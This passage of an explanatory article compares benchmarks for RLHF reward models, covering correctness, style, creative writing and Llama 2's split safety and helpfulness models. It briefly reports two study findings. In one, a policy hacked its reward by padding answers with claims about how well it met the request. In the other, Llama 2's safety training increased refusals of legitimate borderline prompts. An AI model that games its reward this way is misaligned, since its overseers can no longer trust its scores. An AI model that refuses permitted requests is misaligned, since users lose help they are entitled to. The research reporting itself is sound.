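| Skywork | 62.5 | 38.1 | 66.7 | 92.0 | 92.3 |
| Both | 74.3 | 44.4 | 61.7 | 89.6 | 90.7 |

Switching from Tulu to Skywork data lowers the score on facts by 13 points and raises the score on focus by 16. Training on both keeps most of each dataset's advantage. On maths, the starting model matters more. A reward model built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which is strong at maths, scored 71.6% after training on both datasets, while one built on a Llama model ten times larger scored 69.9%.

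These results suggest that developers can correct some of the unevenness by adding preference data. For maths, they may need a different starting model, because the reward model has to be able to follow the solution.

### Ties: scoring equally good answers alike

The question "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven correct answers. A good reward model should give "red" and "green" similar scores, both much higher than the score for "brown". A test that only counts how often the correct response scores highest can't measure these gaps.

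The Ties score combines two checks:

- **Order:** every correct answer must score higher than every wrong one.
- **Gap:** the distance from the lowest-scoring correct answer down to the highest-scoring wrong one must be larger than the distance between the highest and lowest correct answers.

Suppose the policy writes "red", "green", "violet" and "brown", and two reward models score them as follows. The table also gives the RLOO advantages.

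| | Red | Green | Violet | Brown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X, scores | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 0.5 |
| Model X, advantages | 1.03 | 0.77 | 0.50 | −2.30 |
| Model Y, scores | 6.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Model Y, advantages | 4.50 | 0.50 | −2.17 | −2.83 |

Both models pass the order check. Model X also passes the gap check, since its scores for violet and brown differ by 2.1 points and its scores for red and violet by only 0.4. Model Y fails the gap check because it scores violet only 0.5 points away from brown but 5 points away from red. Training a policy on Y's scores would discourage "violet" almost as strongly as "brown", and the policy would drift towards always answering "red". Malik and colleagues included the gap check because the push towards correct answers should be stronger than the push towards less variety.

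Ties can detect a reward model that spreads its scores over the wrong differences, but not score compression that shrinks every gap equally. Both distances come from the same prompt, so dividing all of X's scores by ten would leave the result unchanged.

A high average doesn't guarantee a high Ties score. LMUnit has a lower average than Skywork-Reward-V2 but scores 9 points higher on Ties. Size seems to help. A Tulu-based reward model trained on both datasets scored 60.6% with 8 billion parameters and 83.1% with 70 billion. The published figure combines the two checks, so a low score could come from wrong answers scored too high or correct ones scored unevenly. All 102 questions have clear right answers, so a high score doesn't show that a reward model would treat two equally good stories alike.

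Generative reward models can have the opposite problem. When Malik and colleagues had them rate four responses from 1 to 10, the models often gave several the same rating, even when only one of the four was correct. A policy would learn nothing from a group of responses whose ratings were all identical.

### Thirty-two attempts by the same model

During RLHF, all the responses in a group come from one policy. Most of RewardBench 2 instead mixes responses from different models, which may differ in style as well as correctness. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations, a benchmark that is closer to training in this respect.

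For the correctness part of its benchmark, *Preference Proxy Evaluations* uses 2,555 prompts from five existing tests with checkable answers, and 32 responses to each prompt sampled from one of four language models. It reports how often each reward model scores a correct response above an incorrect one, which guessing would do 50% of the time.

| Reward model | Academic questions (MMLU-Pro) | Maths (MATH) | Graduate science (GPQA) | Code (MBPP-Plus) | Instructions (IFEval) |
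|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 77% | 79% | 59% | 68% | 62% |
| OffsetBias-RM-8B | 62% | 68% | 55% | 74% | 62% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 70% | 65% | 57% | 49% | 63% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 67% | 73% | 55% | 44% | 64% |
| Length baseline | 48% | 50% | 48% | 31% | 52% |

None of the reward models scores above 59% on graduate science. Those questions require specialist knowledge, and the same model wrote both the correct and incorrect responses, so the incorrect ones are likely to sound just as confident.

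Reward models differ most on code, perhaps because some have learned to prefer longer programs. The baseline in the bottom row, which always picks the longer answer, is right on only 31% of code pairs. Picking the shorter program would be right on roughly 69%, which only OffsetBias-RM-8B beats. A preference for length would explain why InternLM2-7B-Reward does worse than guessing on code, although other features of the code could too. The same preference would matter little on maths, where length doesn't indicate which answer is correct.

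These reward models date from 2024, so the exact accuracies are old. But the comparison still shows that the same scoring tendency can be harmless on one kind of prompt and reverse the ranking on another.

### Small errors against attractive style

*RM-Bench* (2024) tested such habits with responses that differed subtly in content and also in style. For example, the correct response might be short and plain, and the one with a small mistake long and neatly formatted. Among nearly 40 reward models, even the best struggled to beat guessing when style favoured the wrong response. The implicit scores of models trained with DPO did better than those of ordinary reward models.

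Reward models have improved a great deal since then. Wizwand lists an 8-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward-V2 at 96% overall. That isn't directly comparable with the 2024 finding, because an overall score can include weaker results on the pairs where style favours the wrong response. Even so, a small reward model must now be able to pick the better response in nearly all the pairs in *RM-Bench*.

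### When the prompt decides which response is right

A reward model should not score an answer higher just because its style is attractive, but sometimes the user asks for a particular style. The model then has to score a casual answer higher on one prompt and a formal answer higher on the next.

In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested this by writing prompts to fit the responses. For each of 1,097 starting prompts, a language model wrote four responses that differed in formality, length, technical detail, objectivity and structure. A model then compared the four and wrote a new prompt for each, describing a situation where that response would be the best choice. In a set about armed robbery, for example, the terse, formal definition suits someone preparing legal documents, and the long, chatty explanation suits someone planning a safety workshop for teenagers.

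Each response is therefore right for one prompt and wrong for the other three. A reward model that ignored the prompt would always rank the four responses in the same order, so it would score exactly 25% at picking the best of four and 50% on pairs.

For maths and code, programs checked the responses for correctness, so the responses are meant to differ in style. The safety prompts sound dangerous but are harmless, and Zhou and Li removed all refusals. The table shows how often three of the 24 judges they tested picked the best of four responses.

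| Judge | Chat | Writing | Reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Qwen, 8B) | 56.1% | 45.2% | 42.0% | 53.4% |
| Qwen3-235B, ranking all four together | 53.4% | 43.3% | 48.8% | 51.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, rating each from 1 to 10 | 25.6% | 11.2% | 17.8% | 25.5% |

The highest average of any judge on *RMGAP* was 49.3%. On pairs, the best result was 70.0%, from Skywork's Qwen-based model. Skywork's Llama-based model was also tested on RewardBench 2, which likewise sets one right response against three wrong ones. On safety, it scored 96.7% on RewardBench 2 and 51.8% on *RMGAP*. It scored 77.6% on RewardBench 2's maths prompts and 39.5% on *RMGAP*'s reasoning prompts, which include code. A reward model that is good at finding the correct solution can still be poor at finding the one written for a particular reader.

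Zhou and Li suggest that reasoning is hard to score because derivations and code leave little room for style, so responses differ only slightly. That fits the Skywork models' results, but Qwen3-235B did better on reasoning than on writing.

In the bottom row, Qwen2.5-7B is right on only 33% of pairs of writing responses. This is worse than guessing because the test counts equal ratings as failures. If it did at least as well as a coin toss when its ratings differed, at least 34% of the pairs must have received equal ratings. The same calculation gives at least 16% for reasoning prompts and 1% for chat. These are only minimums, but they suggest that this judge's ratings bunch together most on writing.

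Ranking all four responses together avoids most ties but makes the results unstable. When Zhou and Li worded each prompt in three ways, the complete ranking stayed the same in 58% of cases for Skywork and only 16% for Qwen3-235B. That instability would add noise to training, since slightly rewording a prompt could change which response the policy learns from.

Language models wrote the prompts and responses and did most of the checking, while people inspected a random fifth of the sets. Some of the errors may therefore come from prompts that don't clearly favour one response. Zhou and Li didn't train a policy on any of the scores.

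### Judging a solution without the question

A reward model seems less able to score reasoning without using the prompt, because a solution is correct only if it solves the given problem. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tested how much maths reward models use the question. Unlike the reward models discussed so far, these learned from labels marking solutions as correct or incorrect.

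Xu and colleagues had a language model write several solutions to each problem and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. They then repeated the selection with the question deleted or replaced by one from a different problem. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers on four maths tests. The 1-billion-parameter Llama model wrote eight solutions per problem and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote 16. The two were paired with different reward models.

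| What the reward model was given | Llama, 1B | Qwen, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No selection by a reward model | 24.8 | 64.4 |
| Question and solution | 35.2 | 67.4 |
| Solution only | 32.2 | 67.2 |
| Solution with a different question | 24.0 | 64.7 |

When the question was deleted, the Llama model lost only 3 of the 10.4 points that selection had gained, and the Qwen model lost almost nothing. Substituting the wrong question removed nearly all the gain. Changing the numbers in a question also altered the scores sharply, especially on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

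Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models score a solution more on its consistency than on whether it answers the question. The results support a narrower version of this. Giving the reward models the wrong question hurt their performance, so their scores evidently do depend on whether the question and solution conflict. But a written solution usually repeats enough of the problem for the reward models to rank it without the question. All the solutions in each set were also attempts at the same problem, so the reward models rarely had to reject a good answer to a different problem.

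The risk is greatest when the policy misreads the problem and then reasons correctly. In the £80 coat example, the wrong response took off 20% of the original price, and its arithmetic was consistent. The error can be found only by checking the question, in which the shop cut the new price, so a reward model that mostly checks for consistency could score this response almost as high as the correct one.

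General reward models may use the prompt even less. In Mao and colleagues' test, random prompts did not shift the score gaps on average, whereas a wrong question made Xu and colleagues' reward models almost useless for selection. But the two experiments measured different things, so they don't show how large the difference is.

### From fixed responses to a training run

All these benchmarks use responses written in advance, but the policy's responses keep changing during RLHF. A reward model that is highly accurate on the fixed responses may not be as accurate on the new ones.

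Frick and colleagues compared their benchmark with the results of actual training. Nine reward models each picked responses from the same 128,000 candidates, written by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and the team used each set of picks to train a copy of the Llama model with DPO. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models, then cast 12,190 votes on the trained models. The original model had a rating of 1178. Training with the best reward model raised it to 1216, but training with four of the nine left it at 1172 to 1176, a drop within the margin of error.

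Accuracy on human preferences predicted these ratings better than the other measures did. The correlation rose to 0.80 when Frick and colleagues judged each reward model by its weaker categories of prompt instead of its average. They suspect that a policy can exploit any domain where the reward model is weak. Nine reward models are too few to settle this, but the result is a reason to be wary of a reward model with a good average and one very low score.

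Malik and colleagues found a larger mismatch when they used PPO, in which the reward model scores new responses throughout training. They trained the same 8-billion-parameter Tulu model with 17 reward models. They also measured how well each reward model picked the best of 16 responses that the Tulu model had written before PPO. The last two columns average different sets of tasks, so scores are comparable only within each column.

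| Reward model built on | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Skywork and Tulu | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu 8B | Skywork and Tulu | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 8B | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 8B | Tulu, a poor model | 21.9 | 39.7 | 54.2 |

The Tulu model scored 54.1 before PPO. Training with the Llama-based reward model, which had the highest benchmark score of the 17, barely improved that score, while training with a Tulu-based reward model that scored 23 points lower on the benchmark raised it by 6 points. Among reward models that shared the policy's origin and had trained on similar prompts, those with benchmark scores from about 50 to 69 produced policies that performed nearly the same. Reward models with very low benchmark scores did produce poor policies, so the benchmark can still rule out bad candidates.

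Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly prefer text from their own base model's family, which could explain part of the mismatch. This preference can change the ranking in a benchmark with responses from many models, but it matters less in training, where every response in a group comes from the same policy.

That preference doesn't explain the Llama-based reward model's failure. It was the best of the 17 at choosing among the Tulu model's own responses before PPO began, so a test on the policy's early responses would have missed the problem too. Malik and colleagues attribute the failure to the different origins of the policy and reward model, and a weaker KL penalty did not close the gap. Their experiment doesn't show whether the reward model misranked the responses that the policy wrote later, or ranked them correctly with scores too close together to teach the policy much.

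## Creative writing, where general reward models do little better than chance

None of RewardBench 2's six domains covers stories, poems or speeches, where a response can be free of errors and still be dull. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces WritingPreferenceBench, a test of creative writing with 1,200 pairs of English texts and 600 pairs of Chinese ones. Reward models that output a single score picked the better text 52.7% of the time on average, only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

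### Pairs with the errors taken out

Two creative-writing instructors outlined tasks in 51 categories, from fantasy stories to product reviews, and Gemini 2.5 Pro expanded the outlines into full prompts. One prompt is for a poem about a grandmother's old refrigerator, which no longer cools and is now used as a cupboard. Twenty language models each wrote five responses to every prompt. An automatic filter then removed about 15% of the responses because they had bad grammar or factual errors, or ignored the prompt.

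Trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3. They gave a 3 to original writing fit for publication, a 2 to competent but predictable writing, a 1 to formulaic writing, and a 0 to writing that was off-topic or fundamentally flawed. Two responses became a pair if at least two of three annotators preferred the same one, their scores were at least a point apart, and their lengths did not differ too much.

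These are not close calls. In the English pairs, the preferred texts averaged 2.9 and the rejected ones 1.6.

The filtering was less complete than the paper's title suggests. The annotators' guidelines still covered following the prompt and getting facts right, so some pairs may still differ in correctness. The preferred English texts also averaged 1,450 words, compared with 840 for the rejected ones, although a few very long texts account for much of the gap (the medians are 962 and 792). Favouring longer texts would probably have raised a reward model's accuracy here, which makes 52.7% look worse.

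### Results by genre and language

The table shows the percentage of pairs that each of four models judged correctly. The genre rows cover English pairs. An asterisk marks a model that writes out a verdict. RM-R1 is a series of generative reward models that reason before they choose, and Gemini 2.5 Pro is a general language model with no special training as a judge.

| Genre | RM-Mistral (7B) | Skywork (Llama, 8B) | RM-R1 (Qwen2.5, 7B)* | Gemini 2.5 Pro* |
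|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional documents | 65.2 | 53.6 | 79.3 | 70.3 |
| Promotional writing | 60.0 | 56.3 | 76.0 | 66.5 |
| Non-fiction | 54.8 | 60.6 | 91.4 | 68.0 |
| Fiction | 62.9 | 49.0 | 89.6 | 65.7 |
| Humour | 64.9 | 52.2 | 72.9 | 58.5 |
| Poetry | 72.0 | 56.0 | 92.0 | 80.0 |
| Scripts | 78.3 | 65.2 | 85.9 | 34.8 |
| Role-playing | 44.8 | 41.4 | 65.5 | 72.4 |
| All English | 62.6 | 53.1 | 81.8 | 65.7 |
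| All Chinese | 55.6 | 52.0 | 73.3 | 62.7 |

The average of 52.7% covers four single-score models in two languages. With 1,200 pairs, chance moves a result by about 3 points either way, so RM-Mistral clearly beats guessing with 62.6% on English. The average probably includes a copying error, because the English results for AceMath, a reward model for maths, and a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model are identical in every genre. Leaving out both sets of results raises the average to 54.7%, which is still poor.

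Ying and colleagues compare the 52.7% for single-score models with 81.8% for generative reward models, a figure that comes from only one model in one language. The three generative models average 64.6% over both languages. Another 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 model, built on a different starting model, scored 56.8% on English and 50.3% on Chinese. The two RM-R1 models therefore differ by 25 points on English, almost as much as the 29-point gap between generative and single-score models in the original comparison.

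Reasoning before the verdict isn't enough to judge creative writing well either. Fourteen general language models, several of them built to reason at length, averaged 53.9% as judges. OpenAI's o3 scored 48.1% on English.

The genre figures are less reliable than the totals because some genres have very few pairs. The paper's sharpest contrast, 18.2% against 81.8%, is in Chinese poetry, where the percentages would fit a set of only 11 pairs, with one model getting two right and the other nine. English scripts have only about 23 pairs, but 13 of the 14 general language models scored below 50% on them, and three got just four right. If the models' mistakes were independent, their scores would have fallen on both sides of 50%, so the models may share preferences about scripts that differ from the annotators'. Ying and colleagues found no consistent pattern across languages.

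Later judges have not done much better. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 263 of the same pairs, showing each pair in both orders. GPT-5.2 scored 52.7%, GLM-5.1 59.1%, and Qwen3-32B 61.6% without extended reasoning and 63.9% with it. Giving the judges a list of criteria raised GPT-5.2 to 57.2%, but most of the others scored about the same or slightly worse.

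### Reward models that have seen writing preferences

Jia, Yang and colleagues at Alibaba (2025) found the same weakness and partly fixed it. In *Writing-Zero*, they tested reward models on two sets of Chinese writing, one of essays and literary or workplace pieces (1,036 pairs) and one of everyday messages and social media posts (831 pairs). The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Reward model | Cultural and creative | Everyday | RewardBench |
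|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward (Gemma, 27B) | 56.4 | 56.3 | 94.3 |
| INF-ORM (Llama, 70B) | 56.6 | 54.0 | 95.1 |
| In-house single-score model | 64.7 | 62.8 | 92.9 |
| In-house generative model | 57.5 | 54.8 | 87.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, untrained judge | 53.0 | 46.8 | 84.2 |

The in-house single-score model was trained on 200,000 preference pairs, 30,000 of them about writing. It scored 8 points higher than Skywork-Reward on creative writing and only 1.4 points lower on RewardBench, so a reward model can get better at writing without getting much worse at other tasks. The in-house generative model was trained on only about 10,000 writing pairs. Jia and colleagues had selected pairs in which the preferred text scored high and the gap between the two texts was wide, which removed the close pairs. They had to stop training this model early because the training became too slow.

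The best results for a Bradley–Terry model come from *LitBench* (2025). Fein, Russo and colleagues collected stories from a Reddit forum where people write fiction to a given prompt and readers vote for what they like. Older stories have had longer to collect votes, so they paired two stories only if the one with more votes was posted later. They also required a difference of at least 25% in votes and dropped stories with fewer than 10 votes. The preferred story was the longer one in 65% of the remaining pairs, so they removed pairs until the longer story was preferred in half of them.

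This left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 for testing. A Bradley–Terry model built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model reached 78% accuracy, as did a generative model that answered only "A" or "B". A generative model that wrote out its reasoning first reached 72%. The best judge not trained on these pairs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 73%.

The filtering mattered more than the number of pairs. Fein and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Bradley–Terry model on much larger sets of pairs. Its accuracy levelled off at 65% without the rule about posting times, and at 70% with that rule but no balancing for length. In the second case, the model strongly preferred the longer story.

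*Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion about Bradley–Terry models, using story continuations. Each reward model received character profiles, the plot so far, an outline and two possible next passages. Professional screenwriters had labelled 500 such pairs for testing. Of two reward models trained from the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the generative one reached 68.3% accuracy and the Bradley–Terry one 54.1%. Even the 7-billion-parameter generative model, at 64.5%, was 10 points ahead of the largest Bradley–Terry model.

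### Training data, model form or the test itself

The evidence for training data is the strongest. On *LitBench*, an untrained 8-billion-parameter Llama judge agreed with the readers on 58% of pairs, and a Bradley–Terry model built on a Llama model of that size agreed on 78%. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *UniCreative*, trained a generative model on the *LitBench* pairs and 6,000 pairs of short greetings. It rose from 68.8% to 80.7% on *LitBench*, and a version with only 0.6 billion parameters rose from 47.7% to 72.8%. (One caption describes these figures as agreement with commercial judges, but the comparison figures match *LitBench*'s accuracies against readers' votes.)

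The type of reward model matters much less when both types have plenty of writing data. Generative models lead by between 0 and 3 points on *LitBench*, and the 80.7% result came from a newer starting model.

The storytelling result still needs explaining, since its Bradley–Terry model had also trained on story preferences. It may have had too few good examples. The screenwriters labelled just over 4,000 training pairs, a tenth of *LitBench*'s total, and language models labelled the rest. A generative model starts with some ability to judge stories, as Gemini 2.5 Pro's 60% without any training suggests, whereas a Bradley–Terry model has to learn its scoring layer from scratch. The generative model also trained first on about 1,400 explanations, written by Gemini, that led to the screenwriters' choice. The paper's main text and appendix describe the training data differently, so it isn't clear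 that the two kinds of model learned from the same labels.

Written reasoning lowered accuracy in one study and came with a large gain in the other, and the training methods may explain the difference. Fein and colleagues trained their model to imitate reasoning by GPT-4.1, which agreed with the readers on only 70% of *LitBench* pairs. Their model reached 72%, close to GPT-4.1's accuracy, so it may have learned GPT-4.1's preferences along with its reasoning. Li and colleagues also began with imitation, which produced 63.1% accuracy. They then used reinforcement learning to reward verdicts that matched the labels, which added 5 points.

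Rewarding only the verdict often gives bad reasoning the full reward, because a random guess between two stories is right half the time. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem and addresses it by training a second model on a small set of critiques written by people. This model lists the points that a good critique of a given pair should cover, and a correct verdict earns extra reward according to how many of those points the reasoning gets right. The paper reports gains on seven benchmarks, including *LitBench*.

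The tests also differ in difficulty. *LitBench* uses stories by many people, and its labels combine the votes of many readers. WritingPreferenceBench uses texts by language models, whose writing may vary less. Fein and colleagues also tested their Bradley–Terry model on machine-written fiction. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and 46 people compared the stories that the reward model had scored highest and lowest. Although the difference should have been easiest to see between these extremes, they chose the highest-scoring story 57% of the time and the lowest-scoring story 41% of the time.

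Training data therefore explains most of the gap between general reward models and those trained on writing, and each test's choice of texts and labels explains why 65% on one may be as good as 78% on another. Neither explains the 81.8% on WritingPreferenceBench, which is far above every other model's score. That result needs to be replicated before it is credited to the model's generative form.

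### How much accuracy is possible when readers disagree

Disagreement among readers limits the accuracy of even a perfect reward model, and the limit depends on how many readers decide each label. If 60% of readers prefer story A, a model that picks A will match one random reader's label 60% of the time. If the label is the majority vote of three random readers, A wins when all three prefer it (0.6³ = 0.216) or when exactly two do (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432), so the model will match the label about 65% of the time.

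| Readers who prefer the more popular text | Limit against one reader | Limit against a vote of three |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 65% |
| 70% | 70% | 78% |
| 80% | 80% | 90% |
| 90% | 90% | 97% |

None of these papers reports how often two annotators agreed on its test pairs, the figure needed to pick a row. Ying and colleagues measured agreement while training their annotators, but they published only the rule that two of three had to agree. Requiring a full point between the scores would have removed many evenly split pairs, so the limit on WritingPreferenceBench should be fairly high.

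The best score on a test shows that at least that much accuracy is possible. If the 81.8% is correct, disagreement among readers can't be why other models get 53% on the same English pairs. Accuracy of at least 80.7% is possible on *LitBench*, and at least 68.3% on the storytelling test. Creative taste also seems to be partly shared, since *LitBench* cites psychological research in which expert writers agreed closely when they ranked poetry and prose.

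The result for machine-written stories is harder to interpret because it mixes the reward model's mistakes with disagreement among readers. Leaving out the 2% who chose neither story, readers agreed with the reward model 58% of the time. An accurate reward model could get this result if readers split 60–40 on every pair and it sided with the majority on nine pairs in ten (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58). A much less accurate one could get the same result if readers split 80–20 and it sided with the majority on only 63% of pairs. Each pair had 10 to 13 readers, so the individual votes could help tell these cases apart.

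### Two good stories with the same score

A small gap between two stories' scores is a fault only if readers clearly prefer one of them. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 60–40 split among readers corresponds to a gap of 0.41 points, a 90–10 split to 2.2, and an even split to zero. The evenly spread scores that Song and colleagues proposed for open-ended prompts would put a gap between two stories even when readers are evenly split.

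Annotators for WritingPreferenceBench rated the typical preferred text publishable and the typical rejected one predictable or formulaic, so most single-score models are failing to detect differences that exist. A reward model with accuracy near 50% can still give the two texts very different scores, for example 5 points apart. Training would then push the policy strongly in a random direction, which is worse than the weak push it gets from compressed scores. A judge that rates both texts equally, as Qwen2.5-7B often did on *RMGAP*'s writing prompts, at least gives no push.

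These tests can't show whether a reward model gives similar scores to equally good stories, because their designers removed the pairs that were nearly tied. A suitable test would keep those pairs, have many readers vote on each pair, and compare the score gaps with the splits in the votes.

Even the scores of a reward model that passed such a test would not show why readers split evenly between two stories. Readers may find the stories equally good, or half may love dark stories and the other half funny ones. With one score per story, the gap is zero in both cases. A policy trained on these scores learns nothing about which readers want which story, unless the prompt includes the reader's preference.

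### What the policies gained

Jia and colleagues trained policies with both of their in-house reward models. They used GRPO with the single-score model. For the generative model, which can only compare two texts, they picked one response in each group at random and compared the others with it. Responses that beat this reference got an advantage of +1 and the rest got −1, so a narrow win counted as much as a clear one. They discarded any group of 16 in which 13 or more responses got the same result.

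The table gives scores on WritingBench, a public test that a language model marks out of 10, and on an in-house test scored by a separate reward model whose judgments largely matched people's.

| Starting model | Reward model | WritingBench | In-house test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, base | None | 6.89 | 1.23 |
| | Single-score | 8.87 | 2.83 |
| | Generative | 8.29 | 3.84 |
| Fine-tuned on writing | None | 8.56 | 3.31 |
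| | Single-score | 8.77 | 3.69 |
| | Generative | 8.68 | 3.93 |

The generative model had been 7 points less accurate on creative writing, yet its policies did better on the in-house test. The base model trained with the single-score model learned to hack the reward. Its responses averaged 1,872 in length, with 417 of that explaining how well the response met the request. With the generative model, those averages were 1,292 and 58. Some of the output from the base model trained with the single-score model became gibberish, but that model still had the highest WritingBench score in the table.

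People compared the fine-tuned policies on 166 prompts. They preferred the policy trained with the generative model to its starting point on 47 prompts, preferred the starting point on 13, and had no preference on the other 106. They preferred the same policy to the one trained with the single-score model on 28 prompts and the reverse on 18, with 120 ties, a lead small enough to be chance. The algorithm changed along with the reward model, so the results don't show which of the two prevented the hacking.

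Li and colleagues trained a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model on stories and then with reinforcement learning, and had people compare the results on 300 new prompts. Readers preferred the policy trained with the generative reward model to the starting model 72.4% of the time, and preferred the starting model 17.5% of the time. To isolate the reward model's effect, they kept the training method and swapped in the Bradley–Terry model. Readers preferred the policy trained with the generative model to this one 62.7% of the time. This is the best evidence here that a more accurate reward model for fiction produces better fiction. They didn't compare the Bradley–Terry policy with the starting model, so a reward model with 54% accuracy might still have improved the policy.

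Wei and colleagues raised an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model from 77.1 to 82.4 out of 100 on WritingBench, and from 73.7 to 80.8 on its literature and art prompts. The generative reward model supplied only part of the reward. A response gained 2 points if it beat a randomly chosen response and lost 2 if it was beaten, but it could also lose 5 points for planning when it shouldn't, or for failing to plan when it should, and up to 5 more for being the wrong length. Those penalties may account for much of the gain, which was measured on the same test that gave its highest mark to gibberish.

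## Safety prompts, and why Llama 2 used two reward models

Suppose one person asks a chatbot how to cheat customers by selling them cars that don't run, and another asks for a recipe for Christmas Crack, a sweet made from crackers, toffee and chocolate. The chatbot answers both with "I can't help with that." A reward model should score this refusal high for the first request and low for the second, so its score has to depend on the prompt as well as the reply.

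RLOO and GRPO compare the refusal only with the policy's other responses to the same prompt, and a reward model can sometimes rank these correctly without reading the prompt. Advice on hiding engine faults is harmful whatever the question was, so a reward model could score it below the refusal, and the recipe above it, from the responses alone. But it needs the prompt to rank a bare refusal against one that adds a paragraph on why the request is wrong, because that paragraph improves the reply to the car dealer and makes the reply to the cook worse.

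Both prompts come from *Llama 2* (Touvron and colleagues, 2023), Meta's paper on its chat models of the same name. Meta dealt with the problem by training one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety.

### What each of Meta's models learned

Touvron and colleagues expected a single reward model to have difficulty scoring both helpfulness and safety because the two sometimes conflict. The model would have to identify the better response and also detect whether the prompt was meant to provoke harm. Collecting the two kinds of preferences separately also let the team give annotators different guidelines for each. For safety, annotators wrote prompts meant to elicit unsafe behaviour, chose the safer of two responses, and recorded whether each response was safe.

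The helpfulness reward model's training data also included safety comparisons, and about a tenth of the safety reward model's data concerned helpfulness. The table gives each model's accuracy in percent on both of Meta's test sets.

| Test pairs | Safety model | Helpfulness model |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, all pairs | 64.5 | 62.8 |
| Safety, "significantly better" | 94.3 | 89.9 |
| Safety, "slightly better" | 65.7 | 63.8 |
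| Helpfulness, all pairs | 56.2 | 63.2 |
| Helpfulness, "significantly better" | 64.6 | 80.7 |
| Helpfulness, "slightly better" | 53.8 | 60.9 |

Each model did best on its own test, but the safety model trailed by 7 points on helpfulness, while the helpfulness model trailed by less than 2 points on safety. The helpfulness model is the closest here to a single reward model for both jobs, so these figures only weakly support adding a second.

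The safety model's accuracy also depended heavily on the pair of responses it was comparing. When one response was safe and the other unsafe, it chose correctly 94.3% of the time. When both were safe, as in the paracetamol example, its accuracy was 56.9%, and those pairs made up 47% of the safety data. The model was much better at detecting unsafe responses than at ranking safe ones. Other reward models may have the same weakness. That would help explain why a Skywork model did so much worse on safety in *RMGAP*, which contains no refusals, than in RewardBench 2.

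Touvron and colleagues added a second loss to the safety model's training, based on the safe and unsafe labels. This loss raised the share of unsafe responses that scored below 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 73% to 90%. Preference pairs alone don't determine the prompt offset, so a fixed cut-off could be stricter on some prompts than on others. Labels for single responses help to set that offset, which mattered because Meta's next step relied on a cut-off.

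### The rule that chose between the scores

For training with PPO, Meta used one of the two scores for each response:

- the safety score, if the prompt had a safety tag or the safety score was below 0.15
- the helpfulness score in all other cases.

The tag marked prompts that might draw an unsafe response. The 0.15 threshold was meant to catch unsafe responses to other prompts. On Meta's safety test, 89% of the responses below the threshold were unsafe, but it caught only 55% of the unsafe responses.

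The paper prints two responses on which the reward models disagreed. The last two columns apply the rule to them.

| Response | Safety | Helpfulness | Score with tag | Score without tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains how to set up a Ponzi scheme | 0.21 | 0.98 | 0.21 | 0.98 |
| Refuses to help cheat car buyers | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.20 |

With the tag, the refusal scores high and the Ponzi explanation low. Without it, both results reverse, and the threshold doesn't prevent this because the explanation's safety score of 0.21 is above 0.15. The score therefore depends on the prompt largely through the tag. If someone mistakenly tagged the Christmas Crack prompt because of the word "crack", the score would come from the safety model, and a refusal could score very high.

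Meta then rescaled the chosen score in two steps. It first applied the logit, log(p / (1 − p)), which reverses the function σ that had squeezed the scores between 0 and 1. The logit turns 0.98 into 3.9, 0.95 into 2.9, 0.21 into −1.3 and 0.20 into −1.4. Meta then whitened the scores, subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation. Touvron and colleagues found that this made training more stable and kept the scores in proportion to the KL penalty.

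Whitening all the scores together doesn't put the two reward models on a common scale. Suppose the safety model gives two responses to one prompt logits of 3 and −3, and the helpfulness model gives two responses to another prompt logits of 1 and −1. The standard deviation of the four logits is 2.24, so whitening turns them into 1.34, −1.34, 0.45 and −0.45. The gap on the safety prompt is still three times as wide as the gap on the other prompt, even if the difference in quality isn't three times as large.

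The threshold can also produce strange comparisons between responses to the same untagged prompt. Suppose two responses both have helpfulness scores of 0.9, but their safety scores are 0.16 and 0.14. The first keeps its helpfulness score, a logit of 2.2, while the second gets its safety score, a logit of −1.8, so a difference of 0.02 in safety becomes a gap of 4 points. A third response that is perfectly safe but useless, with a helpfulness score of 0.05, gets a logit of −2.9 and ranks below the second response, even though the second fell below the safety threshold.

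Separate reward models didn't prevent excessive refusals either. Meta kept about 900,000 helpfulness samples in the policy's training and gradually added up to 100,000 safety samples. Meta's reward models gave the policy higher safety scores on average and about the same helpfulness scores, but the policy also refused more legitimate requests. These refusals remained rare on ordinary prompts, at about 0.05%, but were much more common on 210 borderline prompts written to sound dangerous, including one about a candy called Christmas Crack.

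### One reward model for both aims

Anthropic had tried the single-model approach a year earlier. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected two sets of comparisons for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In one, crowdworkers asked for help and chose the more helpful response. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful responses and chose the more harmful one, which became the rejected response in training.

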